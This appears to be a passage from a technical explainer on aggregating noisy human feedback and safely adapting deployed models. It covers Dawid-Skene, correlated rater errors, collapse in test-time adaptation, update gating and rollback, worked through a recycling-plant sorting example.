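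The comparisons can also show how much of the disagreement comes from slips. If two workers differ only because each slips 5% of the time, they should agree with each other on about 90.5% of items, as often as each repeats their own answer. If they agree on only 80%, their settled answers must differ on about 13% of items. Reference items show whether one of them is mistaken about those items or is applying a different rule.

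The labelling system in *Lean Crowdsourcing* (Branson, Van Horn and Perona, 2017) diagnoses errors in a similar way. Online workers clicked on parts of birds in photographs. The system treats a click far from all the others as a gross mistake. It attributes smaller errors to the worker if that person's clicks scatter on every photograph, or to the photograph if everyone's clicks scatter there. For instance, the exact position of a bird's belly can be unclear to anyone.

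### Majority vote and Dawid-Skene

The simplest way to combine raters' answers is to take the most common one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority vote implicitly assumes that raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. A weighted vote drops the assumption of equal reliability, but the weights then have to be found.

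Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate them without knowing any of the right answers, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working with patient records, in which different observers may record different facts about the same person. Their method describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true class. It then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

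1. Start with a guess at the true class of every item, such as the majority vote.
2. For each rater, work out how often they gave each answer to items of each class. An item that is 70% likely to be steel counts as 0.7 of a steel item.
3. Work out how common each class is.
4. For each item, multiply the frequency of each class by the probability that these raters would give these answers if that class were the true one. Divide by the total to get new probabilities.
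5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

For right-or-wrong feedback, the "class" is whether the model's label is right. Suppose the procedure has settled on accuracies of 0.9 for worker A and 0.6 for workers B and C, whether the label is right or wrong. All three judge a can that the model has called "aluminium". A answers "right", and B and C answer "wrong". If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, then

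- "right" scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- "wrong" scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

and the probability of "right" is 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8. A majority vote would give the model a reward of −1. The expected reward is 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6. It would take six workers like B and C, all answering "wrong", to outweigh A.

The accuracies come from how often the workers agree. For a worker with the same accuracy on right and wrong labels, define the edge as twice the accuracy minus one, so that a worker who guesses has an edge of zero. With independent errors, twice the agreement rate of two workers, minus one, equals the product of their edges. A agrees with B on 58% of items and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. The products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so

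edge of A = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

which is an accuracy of 0.9. (An edge of −0.8 fits equally well, so the plant also has to assume that its workers usually do better than chance.)

Dawid-Skene needs a lot of data when some of the raters are weak. With only these three workers, the plant would need about 10,000 shared items to estimate A's accuracy with a standard error of five percentage points. About 36 reference items would give the same precision. Dawid-Skene is more practical with a larger group of fairly accurate raters, and the plant can include any reference items it already has in the calculation, with their true class fixed.

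In a simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the extra detail in the confusion matrix helped recover true labels when raters missed correct matches more often than they accepted false ones. With three raters per item, majority vote and a reliability-weighted vote each recovered 79.4% of the true labels, while Dawid-Skene, which uses the confusion matrix, recovered 88.1%. Its lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when errors did not depend on the true class and no rater was worse than chance. Neither test included mistakes that several raters share, because each simulated rater had only personal error rates.

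The extra detail also has a price. With ten materials to choose from, each worker has 90 separate error rates to estimate. And the basic method gives a worker the same error rates on every image of a class, however bad the glare. GLAD, an extension that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

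A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in image datasets, uses a model of this kind to combine its raters' votes. It estimates that the combined verdict is wrong for 8.4% of the images in its search for label errors and 1.3% in its search for near-duplicates. GLAD still assumes that a right answer exists, so it would treat the yoghurt pot as a very hard item.

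### When raters share a mistake

Suppose B and C sit at the same screen, with the same reflection on it, and always give the same answer, so their agreement with each other is 100%. Each is still right only 60% of the time and still agrees with A on 58% of items. The formula now gives A an edge of √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, which is an accuracy of 58%, and it gives B and C an accuracy of 100%. The plant would ignore A, its best worker, and accept every mistake that B and C make.

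Real raters rarely match this closely, but weaker dependence between raters causes the same kind of error. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three language models as raters, two of which share training data and instructions. Dawid-Skene treats agreement between those two as independent evidence, although some of it reflects shared faults.

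If every pair of raters has the same correlation ρ between their errors, N raters are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that judged texts, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 in all, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three.

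The figure may well be lower for people, but they share mistakes too. Most of the online workers in Branson and colleagues' tests mistook scorpion spiders for scorpions, which they resemble. The system still labelled one such image "scorpion" after 14 workers had answered.

Asking more people the same question does not help in such a case. Imagine that 80% of the model's labels are right, and that workers accept a right label 95% of the time. Half of the wrong labels are obvious, and workers accept them only 20% of the time. The other half are convincing, and workers accept them 95% of the time. If five workers in a row accept a label, a program that knows only the average acceptance rate for wrong labels, 57.5%, and treats the answers as independent would calculate a 98% chance that the label is right. The true probability is 89%, and further approvals will barely raise it, because workers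 accept a convincing mistake as often as a right label.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, call this aliasing. Their program keeps a joint estimate of whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting the answers. After each answer, it can accept the label, request another inspection, request a fresh label, send the item to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. In synthetic tests where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, the joint estimate reduced the expected cost by an average of 4.65% compared with estimating the two separately. The gain is small and the tests with real raters used text, but the reasoning still applies to the plant. After two workers have accepted "aluminium", a third approval is less useful than a magnet test or an answer from someone who names the material without seeing the label.

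### Asking until the answer is certain enough

Judging one can three times uses two answers that could have gone to other cans. If raters err independently 20% of the time and right and wrong labels are equally common, three answers provide 0.83 bits of information in total when each is about a different can, but 0.59 bits when all are about the same one. When errors are random, it is usually better to spread the questions across more cans and let the errors average out over many updates. Repeated answers are most useful for measuring raters' reliability and for items where a mistake would have serious consequences.

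Branson and colleagues' system decides how many answers each image needs as they come in:

1. It obtains one new answer for each image in a batch of unfinished ones.
2. It re-estimates the true labels and the workers' skills.
3. It retrains a vision model on the current labels and uses the model's calibrated probabilities as the starting odds for each image.
4. It calculates the risk of accepting the best label so far. For right-or-wrong questions, this is the probability that the label is wrong.
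5. It finishes the image if the risk is below a threshold, and otherwise returns it to the queue.

With a threshold of 2%, the can that A, B and C judged would stay in the queue, because the risk is 20%. Another "right" from a worker as good as A would reduce the risk to 2.7%, still above the threshold, so the system would ask for another judgment.

To test their system, Branson and colleagues collected 4,000 photographs for each of three search terms, including "scorpion", and had 15 online workers say whether each photograph matched. They replayed these answers in random order. On the scorpion photographs, the system needed 1.37 workers per image to do as well as a majority vote of all 15. With a stricter threshold, it used 1.93 workers per image, and its error rate fell from 5.1% to 4.1%. The vision model alone reduced the number of answers by a factor of 2.4, and some images needed no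 human answer.

Step 3 is risky when the vision model also learns from the rewards. For the can, the starting odds were even and the expected reward was 0.6. If the plant's model is 95% confident in "aluminium" and the program starts from that figure, the same three answers give a probability of 98.7% and a reward of 0.97. The increase comes entirely from the model's confidence, which may be wrong after a change of lamps. A plant that uses combined answers as rewards should take its starting odds from recent reference items instead.

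*Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2018) later extended the method to large numbers of classes and to workers who can see earlier answers, which makes their own answers less independent. An expert can also use the remaining risk to decide which images to review first.

Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) added newer ways of learning from unlabelled images in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*. Their system correctly labelled 80% of about 126,000 photographs in 100 classes, using an average of 0.35 answers per image. The 2017 system needed 2.7 times as many. Training on unlabelled images sometimes set off a damaging feedback cycle, which they had to correct.

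Liao and colleagues made their simulated raters unusually realistic by collecting 2,680 labels from 67 online workers and copying the workers' patterns of mistakes. The workers named 76% of everyday objects correctly but only 43% of dog breeds, and they confused some pairs of classes far more than others. When the simulated workers spread their errors evenly over all classes, the system appeared to need far fewer answers than it really did. The random flips in the tests of BiTTA and FETA may also have been easier to handle than real mistakes.

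### Rewards that keep the spread of opinion

Suppose four of five workers accept a label and one rejects it. If the label must be either right or wrong and each worker is independently right 80% of the time, the probability that the label is right is 98.5%, and the expected reward is +0.97. If the workers all understood the item perfectly but disagree about the rule, that calculation doesn't apply. The average of their rewards is +0.6, and the split itself is a fact about the item. A program can't tell from the votes alone which figure to use, so the cause of the disagreement has to be diagnosed before the votes are combined.

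Keeping the average as the reward does not make the model reproduce the split. Say that 70% of workers accept "plastic" for a certain kind of pot, so that the average reward is +0.4. Each update with a positive reward still raises the probability of "plastic", and it continues to do so until the model is certain. To make the probability p settle at the workers' share q, the program can train on the share itself with the loss

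−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

This combines the ordinary loss for "right" with the complementary loss for "wrong". The push on the label's score is then q − p.

| Model's probability of "plastic" | Push from an average reward of +0.4 | Push from the share, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.70 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.02 | −0.25 |

The spread is useful if the plant can do something other than choose a bin. Suppose a wrongly sorted pot costs five times as much as sorting it by hand. If there is a 30% chance that the buyer will object, the expected cost of putting the pot in the plastic bin is 1.5 times that of sorting it by hand, so the arm should leave it for a person. A model trained on the majority answer would give "plastic" a probability close to 1, and the arm would never leave the pot for a person.

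There is also a good argument for a single answer. The buyer's contract may specify the correct label, in which case the minority is wrong. Even without a contract, the share of votes reflects mistakes as well as opinions, so a model trained on it also learns how often workers make mistakes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), 747 online workers relabelled the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with three labels for each image. They chose "automobile" more often than "truck" and "horse" more often than "deer", although the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Each photograph has a correct label, so this bias is an error that a model should not learn.

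In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the confidence assigned to combined answers matches their accuracy. They used 39 sets of human labels, including CIFAR-10H, which records how people's labels vary for the same CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, the majority's share of the votes was lower than its accuracy, while Dawid-Skene's confidence was higher than its accuracy. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote and 13.6 for Dawid-Skene.

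Part of the reason is that if a very large crowd of independent raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but its share of the vote stays near 70%. Singer and colleagues prove that in a large crowd the vote share can be an accurate probability only if the average rater makes almost no mistakes. They leave errors that raters share to future work, but such errors would make Dawid-Skene overconfident in just the way they observed.

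Their basic correction, temperature scaling, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. They choose T using items with known answers. With T = 2, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.875, and the expected reward falls from 0.96 to 0.75. Temperature scaling reduced Dawid-Skene's gap to 5.9 points, but majority vote's only to 10.6. Averaging the two methods' probabilities before scaling reduced majority vote's gap to 8.5.

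It makes sense for the plant to use a single answer for a can's material, because it can check with a magnet which raters were right. For the pot, the plant should get a ruling from the buyer if it can. It should keep the spread of raters' answers only while the rule is undecided or if different buyers want different things.

### When one rater's standard changes

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise).

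The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it was, depending on the group, bad (the dog walked through the green squares), alright (it avoided them by a long route) or good (it took the shortest safe route). In the third round, every dog took the long route. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that round, when the dog did the same thing in all three groups.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median |
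|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step if it improved on what they had seen before, and criticised it otherwise. If a program treated their feedback as a fixed property of the step, the three groups of raters would seem to disagree, even though they all wanted the dog to do the same thing.

COACH, the learning method in the same paper, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the agent's usual behavior. If the long route is worth 6 points, the short one 10 and the green squares 0, the long route has an advantage of +6 for the bad dog and −4 for the good one. COACH uses the feedback in place of the reward in the REINFORCE update.

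As the agent learns to choose a good action every time, that action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a trainer who stops praising it does no harm. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the method reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage.

The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. For the alright dog, the long route was normal behaviour, so its advantage was zero, but people gave that dog the harshest feedback on average. (The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant.)

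MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot with a camera, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between two objects. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds and learned each behaviour in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. In one test, the trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then later rewarded it once for staying. The single reward was smaller than the burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how each method worked.

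An operator's verdict on how well the arm grips a can probably depends on how good the model is, though a verdict on whether the can is aluminium should not. An operator may praise a clumsy grip in the first week, when the arm has been dropping everything, and reject the same grip in the third. Replaying the old praise would then teach the arm to be clumsy again. The plant could use such feedback once and discard it, or ask a question with a fixed standard, such as whether the can stayed in the gripper. It could also occasionally show the operator a few recordings from the first week to measure how much their standard has changed.

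### Repeated answers about the same action

If the standard stays put, conflicting answers from one person can be combined by counting. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues give a formula for this in *Policy Shaping* (2013), as part of a method called Advise. Let C be the rater's consistency, which is one minus the flip rate, and let Δ be the number of "right" answers minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is

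C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With a consistency of 0.8, three "right" answers and one "wrong" give Δ = 2, and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. The expected reward is +0.88, while the plain average of the four rewards is +0.5.

Only the difference between the two counts matters, so 30 "right" answers and 28 "wrong" ones also give 0.94. But a rater with a consistency of 0.8 should produce a split of about 46 to 12 over 58 answers. A nearly even split suggests that the action is a borderline case or that the standard has changed, and the formula accounts for neither. Ten approvals followed by ten rejections give 0.5, even if the rater changed standards and now consistently rejects the action. Counting only recent answers would help in that case.

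Advise converts the answers into a probability for each action rather than a reward, assuming that only one action is best in each situation. It then multiplies this by the probability the agent has learned from the task's own reward. Griffith and colleagues compared it with three methods that convert feedback into a reward, on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The simulated rater used a table of the best moves that a person had prepared in advance. Advise did best in six of eight tests. When the rater answered half the time with a consistency of 0.8, Advise came first in Frogger but third in Pac-Man. The simulated rater's errors were independent of one another, so a real person who remembers the last answer would be less informative.

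### Letting the crowd steer exploration

Another way to limit the damage from disagreement is to keep the raters' answers out of the reward altogether. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, do this with a method called HuGE, for robots that have to reach a goal such as a particular arrangement of blocks:

1. People look at two situations the robot has already reached and say which is closer to the goal.
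2. A network learns from these comparisons to estimate how close any situation is.
3. The robot returns to a situation that looks promising, with some randomness in the choice, and tries random movements from there.
4. The policy learns from the recordings by treating whatever the robot reached as if it had been the goal all along.

In step 4, a recording of the robot knocking over a cup becomes a correct example of how to knock over a cup, whatever the raters thought of it. Raters' mistakes therefore cannot teach the robot anything false and can only lead it to explore in unhelpful places.

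The main tests of HuGE used six simulated tasks, with a program supplying the feedback. HuGE did better than a method that learned a reward from the same kind of comparisons. When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to the answers, HuGE took longer to learn but still succeeded.

In one experiment, 109 non-experts in 13 countries answered questions about a simulated kitchen task whenever it suited them, giving 2,678 answers in total. The robot learned faster from these people than from a simulated rater. It also did better than with 1,670 answers from only four people, so the variety of raters did no visible harm, though the larger group also gave more answers. A physical robot that started with five demonstrations learned to pick up and place an object from about 130 answers given over 20 hours.

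The approach needs a goal that the robot can recognise without help. The sorting line has no such goal, because a mislabelled can is not a correct example of anything. But the plant can still separate guidance from reward, as the approach does. It could use workers' answers to choose which items go to the magnet, starting with those the workers disagree about, and update the model only with the magnet's results.

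## Updating a live model without damaging it

A model that adapts during use can lose most of its accuracy even when raters are judging its outputs. Lee and colleagues added right-or-wrong feedback from a simulated rater to several existing adaptation methods and tested them on CIFAR100-C, a set of damaged photographs in 100 classes. With TENT, which trains a model to be more confident in its own predictions, the model classified 49.70% of the images correctly under the first kind of damage and 2.62% under the fifteenth. EATA, which adds safeguards to the same idea, averaged 2.24%, compared with 33.18% for the unadapted model and the 1% expected from random guessing.

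| Method | CIFAR10-C, no feedback | CIFAR10-C, feedback | CIFAR100-C, no feedback | CIFAR100-C, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 53.42% | 80.49% | 18.57% | 20.89% |
| EATA | 74.16% | 75.17% | 2.46% | 2.24% |
| SoTTA | 81.65% | 81.03% | 59.85% | 27.96% |

Feedback greatly improved TENT's poor results when there were ten classes but hardly helped when there were 100. SoTTA, which trains on its most confident predictions, did far worse on CIFAR100-C with feedback than without it. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of methods like these to fixed filtering rules, but SoTTA used the same filter with and without feedback, so the filter alone can't explain the drop.

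### How confident mistakes spread

TENT adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, whether or not they are right.

Suppose equal numbers of aluminium and steel cans come down the recycling plant's line. The model gives aluminium a probability of 0.73 for each aluminium can and 0.38 for each steel one, so it labels every can correctly. TENT can change only one parameter, a number that the model adds to aluminium's score on every image. With p as the probability of aluminium, each can pushes that number by

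p · (1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p))

An aluminium can pushes it up by 0.20, and a steel can pushes it down by 0.12. The push from steel is smaller because the model is less sure about steel. The average push is +0.04, which makes aluminium slightly more likely for all cans. This weakens the push from steel, so the next update is larger. After eight updates with a step size of one, the probability of aluminium for a steel can passes 0.5. The model now classifies every can as aluminium, and both kinds of can push in the same direction. Entropy has fallen, but accuracy has also fallen, from 100% to 50%.

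Something similar seems to have happened when Lee and colleagues gave TENT one image at a time from CIFAR10-C. Its accuracy was 10.01% on each of fourteen kinds of image damage in a row, about what a model would score by giving every image the same label.

A few judgements may not be enough to stop a model from collapsing when there are many classes. Once a 100-class model has started to collapse, nearly all the feedback it gets is "wrong", and each "wrong" rules out only one class. Feedback therefore becomes less informative as the model gets worse. This would explain why feedback helped TENT much more with ten classes, though nobody has tested this directly.

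BiTTA can also collapse. When Lee and colleagues replaced its dropout average with an average over altered copies of each image, accuracy on CIFAR10-C fell from 66.22% under the first type of image corruption to 11.71% under the last.

### Several rounds of adaptation

A method that looks safe in a short test can also fail in a longer one. Wang and colleagues adapted navigation agents over three rounds in REVERIE's unfamiliar buildings, using simulated feedback, and measured success after each round. ATENA, which applies one verdict to a whole route, beat the unadapted agent in the first round but then got worse and ended below it. FETA, which updates the agent at a single judged step, improved in every round.

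Wang and colleagues suggest that ATENA kept reinforcing bad steps on successful routes and discouraging good steps on failed ones. This explanation is reasonable, but the methods also differ in their losses and in how they select queries. Three rounds are few for a system meant to run for months, and success in unfamiliar buildings doesn't show whether the agent can still navigate familiar ones.

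### Changing fewer parameters, by smaller amounts

Letting the program change only a small part of the network is not enough to protect it. TENT and EATA both collapsed even though they change only the scale and shift settings in the normalisation layers, about 0.1% of the parameters in ResNet-18. BiTTA and FETA change every parameter and stayed stable in their main tests. A few parameters can still move every prediction towards one class, as the example with the cans shows. The practical advantage of changing so few is that each saved version takes up very little space.

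Smaller steps are probably more useful. SAR and SoTTA both freeze the last block of the network and favour parameter settings where a small change makes little difference. SAR used a quarter of SoTTA's learning rate and, with feedback, reached 60.70% on CIFAR100-C, while SoTTA reached 27.96%. The two methods differ in other ways, so step size can't explain the whole gap. FETA's learning rates are smaller still, at no more than 0.000006.

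Splitting an update into smaller pieces doesn't seem to affect accuracy much. When Lee and colleagues replaced BiTTA's three updates per batch with one at three times the learning rate, accuracy on CIFAR10-C fell from 87.20% to 87.11%.

Even small updates can move a model far from where it started if they all point the same way. At one update a minute, the plant's model changes 1,440 times a day. The program can limit this drift by penalising distance from the released model, but the penalty has to be strong enough. EATA collapsed even though it has such a penalty, which protects the parameters that mattered most for the original task.

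Another remedy, stochastic restoration, resets a small random share of the parameters to their original values after each update. CoTTA, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested, resets 1% at a time. After 60 updates, about 45% of the parameters would have been reset at least once. Lee and colleagues used restoration in BiTTA on Tiny-ImageNet-C to prevent overfitting. But restoration erases useful changes along with harmful ones, so the model has to keep relearning the useful ones.

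### Mixing in stored examples

A model that trains only on new data may forget what it learned before. Replay mixes stored examples into each update. Examples from before release protect old abilities, and recent examples that people have judged let the model learn more from each answer.

Reusing recent answers can make a model less accurate. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. The test used prompt tuning, which adjusts the numbers that represent the wording of those descriptions. One version made at most one update for each labelled image, and the other also replayed earlier labelled images. Replay raised average accuracy from 67.43% to 69.03% on ten varied datasets. On four altered versions of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 58.61% to 56.24%,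 below the 58.47% that CLIP scored without tuning. The labels were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the drop.

There is less evidence for training on old examples. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw one in six training samples from the demonstrations that a robot learned from before release. They chose this share in preliminary tests and do not report results without the old demonstrations.

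The plant could store images of each material under each kind of lighting, with labels confirmed by a magnet or a laboratory test. Images taken under the old lamps are worth keeping if the night shift still uses those lamps, but the plant can reduce their share if the lamps have been permanently removed.

### Keeping a slow-moving average

The plant can keep two copies of the model, one that learns from each batch and one that follows it slowly:

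new average = m · old average + (1 − m) · learning model

The slow copy labels the items on the belt. If an hour of bad judgements damages the learning copy, the slow copy moves only part of the way towards it. The figures in the table are calculated for one update a minute and a learning copy that jumps to a new setting and stays there.

| m | Distance covered in one hour | Time to get halfway |
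|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 7 minutes |
| 0.99 | 45% | 69 minutes |
| 0.999 | 6% | 11.6 hours |

With m at 0.999, a bad hour does little harm, but the model takes nearly 12 hours to get halfway to a good setting for the new lamps. Raising or lowering m affects useful and harmful changes alike.

CoTTA keeps a moving average of the model's weights with a decay of 0.999 per update. On CIFAR100-C with feedback, its accuracy averaged 53.66%, the same as a model that only recalculated its normalisation statistics, so it avoided collapse but gained nothing from the feedback. Each type of image corruption lasted about 156 batches. With one update per batch, the average could move only about 14% of the way towards new weights before the corruption changed. RoTTA, which also keeps a slow average, did slightly better at 55.86%, but it fell to 10.14% on CIFAR10-C when it received one image at a time,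 so averaging doesn't rule out collapse.

(EvoHIL updates its success classifier in the same gradual way.)

### Testing a version before it goes live

All these precautions make damage less likely or slower. A gate checks for damage directly. The program trains a candidate model alongside the live one, tests it on the audit set, and replaces the live model only if the candidate passes.

The test images have to stay out of training. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies a fault detector for factory products that an inspector corrects during use, with known labels standing in for the inspector. In six of fifteen product categories, the detector's score rose on the images available for correction, partly because it had stored pieces of them, but stayed about the same or fell on images it had never used for corrections.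 Measuring only the first score would have made the corrections seem to work in those categories.

A gate also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the plant compares each candidate with the version just before it and accepts a drop of up to half a percentage point, to allow for chance. Twenty candidates in a row could each lose half a point and pass, leaving the model ten points worse. Comparing every candidate with the released model and the best version so far would prevent this. The plant should also set a minimum score for each material, because a model could get better at recognising plastic while it stops recognising steel.

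A live system should switch model versions between batches. Gu and colleagues' robot changes versions only between attempts at a task, so each attempt runs on a single version. This makes it easier to trace a failure to the update that caused it.

### Undoing a bad batch of judgements

A faulty update can pass the gate if the audit set has none of the images on which it makes the model worse. Suppose a software fault swaps the "correct" and "wrong" buttons between two and three in the morning, and someone notices at six. By then the model has learned from 180 reversed judgements and then 540 good ones.

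The program can't simply subtract the bad updates, because they changed the model it used to calculate every later update. It has to restore the version of the model from two o'clock and repeat the later training without the bad answers. The plant could reverse those answers instead of dropping them, but only if it is sure the fault affected all of them.

Restoring the parameters alone isn't enough. BiTTA keeps judged predictions in memory for about 43 batches, so bad answers could go straight back into the restored model. Each saved version should therefore include:

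- the model's parameters and normalisation statistics
- the stored judgements and any replay examples
- the slow-moving average, if there is one
- the internal state of the training program, including its random seed

The plant also has to keep the images that nobody judged, because BiTTA trains on those too. Storage for the models is manageable. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and takes up roughly 45 megabytes, so saving one version an hour for 30 days requires about 32 gigabytes.

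The tests of BiTTA, FETA and the robot system by Gu and colleagues don't include this kind of recovery. Before relying on it, the plant should rehearse it on a copy of the system, with deliberately reversed answers.

### Leaving the weights alone

A program can use judgements without training the model at all. ACTOR, the method in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, keeps the labelled images in a memory and looks them up when the model is unsure:

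1. The model predicts a class. If the entropy is low, the prediction stands.
2. If the entropy is high, ACTOR finds the two most similar images in the memory, once the memory holds at least a few.
3. If both have the same label and their average similarity to the new image is at least 0.85, ACTOR outputs that label.
4. Otherwise the model's prediction stands, and ACTOR requests a label to use for later images.

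Suppose a new can's two nearest images are both labelled "steel", with similarities of 0.92 and 0.84. Their average is 0.88, so ACTOR outputs "steel". If the second similarity were 0.70, the average would be 0.81 and ACTOR would leave the prediction unchanged. It would do the same if one of the two images were labelled "aluminium".

When the labelling budget runs out, ACTOR relaxes the rule. If the two nearest images fail the test, it can still use the nearest one's label if it is among the model's five most likely classes. This would be a weak check at the plant, where five classes are half of the ten materials.

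In the main comparison, ACTOR and the two kinds of prompt tuning received the same correct labels, for up to 10% of the images. Averaged over fifteen datasets, CLIP's accuracy was 61.12% without labels, 65.15% with prompt tuning, 65.20% with prompt tuning and replay, and 67.65% with ACTOR. ACTOR's benefit varied widely between datasets. It raised accuracy from 44.25% to 80.63% on satellite images but made almost no difference on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for ImageNet's classes.

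ACTOR's strict rule, which requires both agreement and closeness, accounts for part of the gain. In a test on five datasets with the same stored labels, a majority vote of the five nearest images reached 67.22% accuracy, and 13.68% of its corrections turned a right prediction into a wrong one. ACTOR's rule reached 69.50% accuracy, and 5.28% of its corrections were harmful. Requiring agreement alone gave 68.78% accuracy, but 11.99% of corrections were harmful, so closeness matters too.

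These results support ACTOR over prompt tuning, but they don't show that it would beat a method like BiTTA, which changes the whole network and also learns from unjudged images. ACTOR also needs full labels, so an answer like "not aluminium" doesn't give it a label to pass on.

ACTOR's designers warn that it may work less well when labels are noisy. Agreement between labels helps guard against random mistakes but, as with majority votes, gives little protection against mistakes that workers share. If workers labelled 20% of steel cans "aluminium" at random, two stored steel cans would share the wrong label only 4% of the time. If glare made workers call 60% of them aluminium, both labels would be wrong 36% of the time and right 16% of the time, so 69% of the matching pairs would have the wrong label.

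### Editing a detector's memory

Abbas and colleagues' fault detector relies entirely on a memory of image patches from products without faults. A frozen network divides each new image into 784 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. The detector compares each patch with its nearest neighbours in the memory, and the patch that differs most from its neighbours sets the score for the whole image. If that score is high enough, the detector reports a fault.

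When the detector flags a product with no defect, the inspector answers "normal" and the program adds patches from that image to the memory if they differ enough from those already stored. When the detector misses a defect, the inspector answers "defect" and the program deletes the five stored patches closest to the most unusual patch in the image.

AUROC measures performance as the probability that a faulty product gets a higher score than a sound one. Abbas and colleagues first built each memory from ten images of sound products. Corrections then significantly improved AUROC in twelve of the fifteen categories and significantly reduced it in none. In the typical category with room to improve, corrections closed 66% of the gap to a memory built from the full training set.

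The benefits were smaller when the memory was already well stocked. Without the filter, corrections significantly improved four categories and significantly harmed four others. With the filter, the same four still improved, and only one category, metal grids, was significantly worse. The filter was needed because redundant patches could overturn correct decisions.

Nearly all the benefit came from adding normal patches. On toothbrushes, deleting patches after missed faults lowered AUROC by 0.013 on average. In an earlier single run, Abbas and colleagues targeted the patch that had set the score, and AUROC fell from 0.811 to between 0.54 and 0.56. The deleted patches also described sound toothbrushes, so those began to look faulty to the detector. An inspector can therefore teach this detector to stop raising false alarms, but not yet to catch the faults it misses.

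The simulated inspector never made a mistake, but a mistake could do serious damage. If an inspector calls a faulty product normal, the program can add as many as 784 patches to a memory that may hold only 78. The filter may not help, because it lets unfamiliar patches through, and patches that show a fault are likely to be unfamiliar.

| | Updating the weights | Storing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing one judgement | Restore an old version and repeat later updates | Delete what the judgement added |
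| What a judgement affects | Potentially every image | Mostly similar images |
| Computing cost | Training after each batch or episode | A search for similar examples |
| Main danger | Gradual or sudden loss of general accuracy | Wrong labels copied to similar images |

Deletion works as an undo only if the program records what each judgement added and keeps anything it removed. Abbas and colleagues' program discards patches at random once the memory reaches 12,000, so a plant would need a saved copy to reverse a correction exactly.

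Storing examples also takes little time. ACTOR added less than half a millisecond per image. Abbas and colleagues estimate that an inspector working at one image a minute needs 13 to 20 minutes for most of the categories that benefit, whereas a formal retraining cycle can take weeks or months.

For the plant, a memory is a good first response to a new bottle design because the mistakes involve similar-looking items and a few labelled images may fix them. New lamps change every image, so they may justify the extra risk of a weight update. The plant could also use the memory immediately and save the same labels for a later, properly tested update.

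### Training a robot while it works

Some models have no simple memory to edit. Gu and colleagues' system, TIDE, updates most of a three-billion-parameter robot model during use. The two-armed robot learned to insert a screwdriver bit, fold a towel, hang a towel and pack a chain into a box. Human operators supervised it and took over when necessary.

TIDE records whether the operator or the policy produced each action. It divides the recording into sequences of 50 actions and labels each one "human" or "policy", leaving out sequences that contain both. During training, the model receives the label as an extra input, so it learns to imitate both kinds of sequence while distinguishing between them. When the robot works alone, the program sets the label to "human" so that the model produces actions like the operator's.

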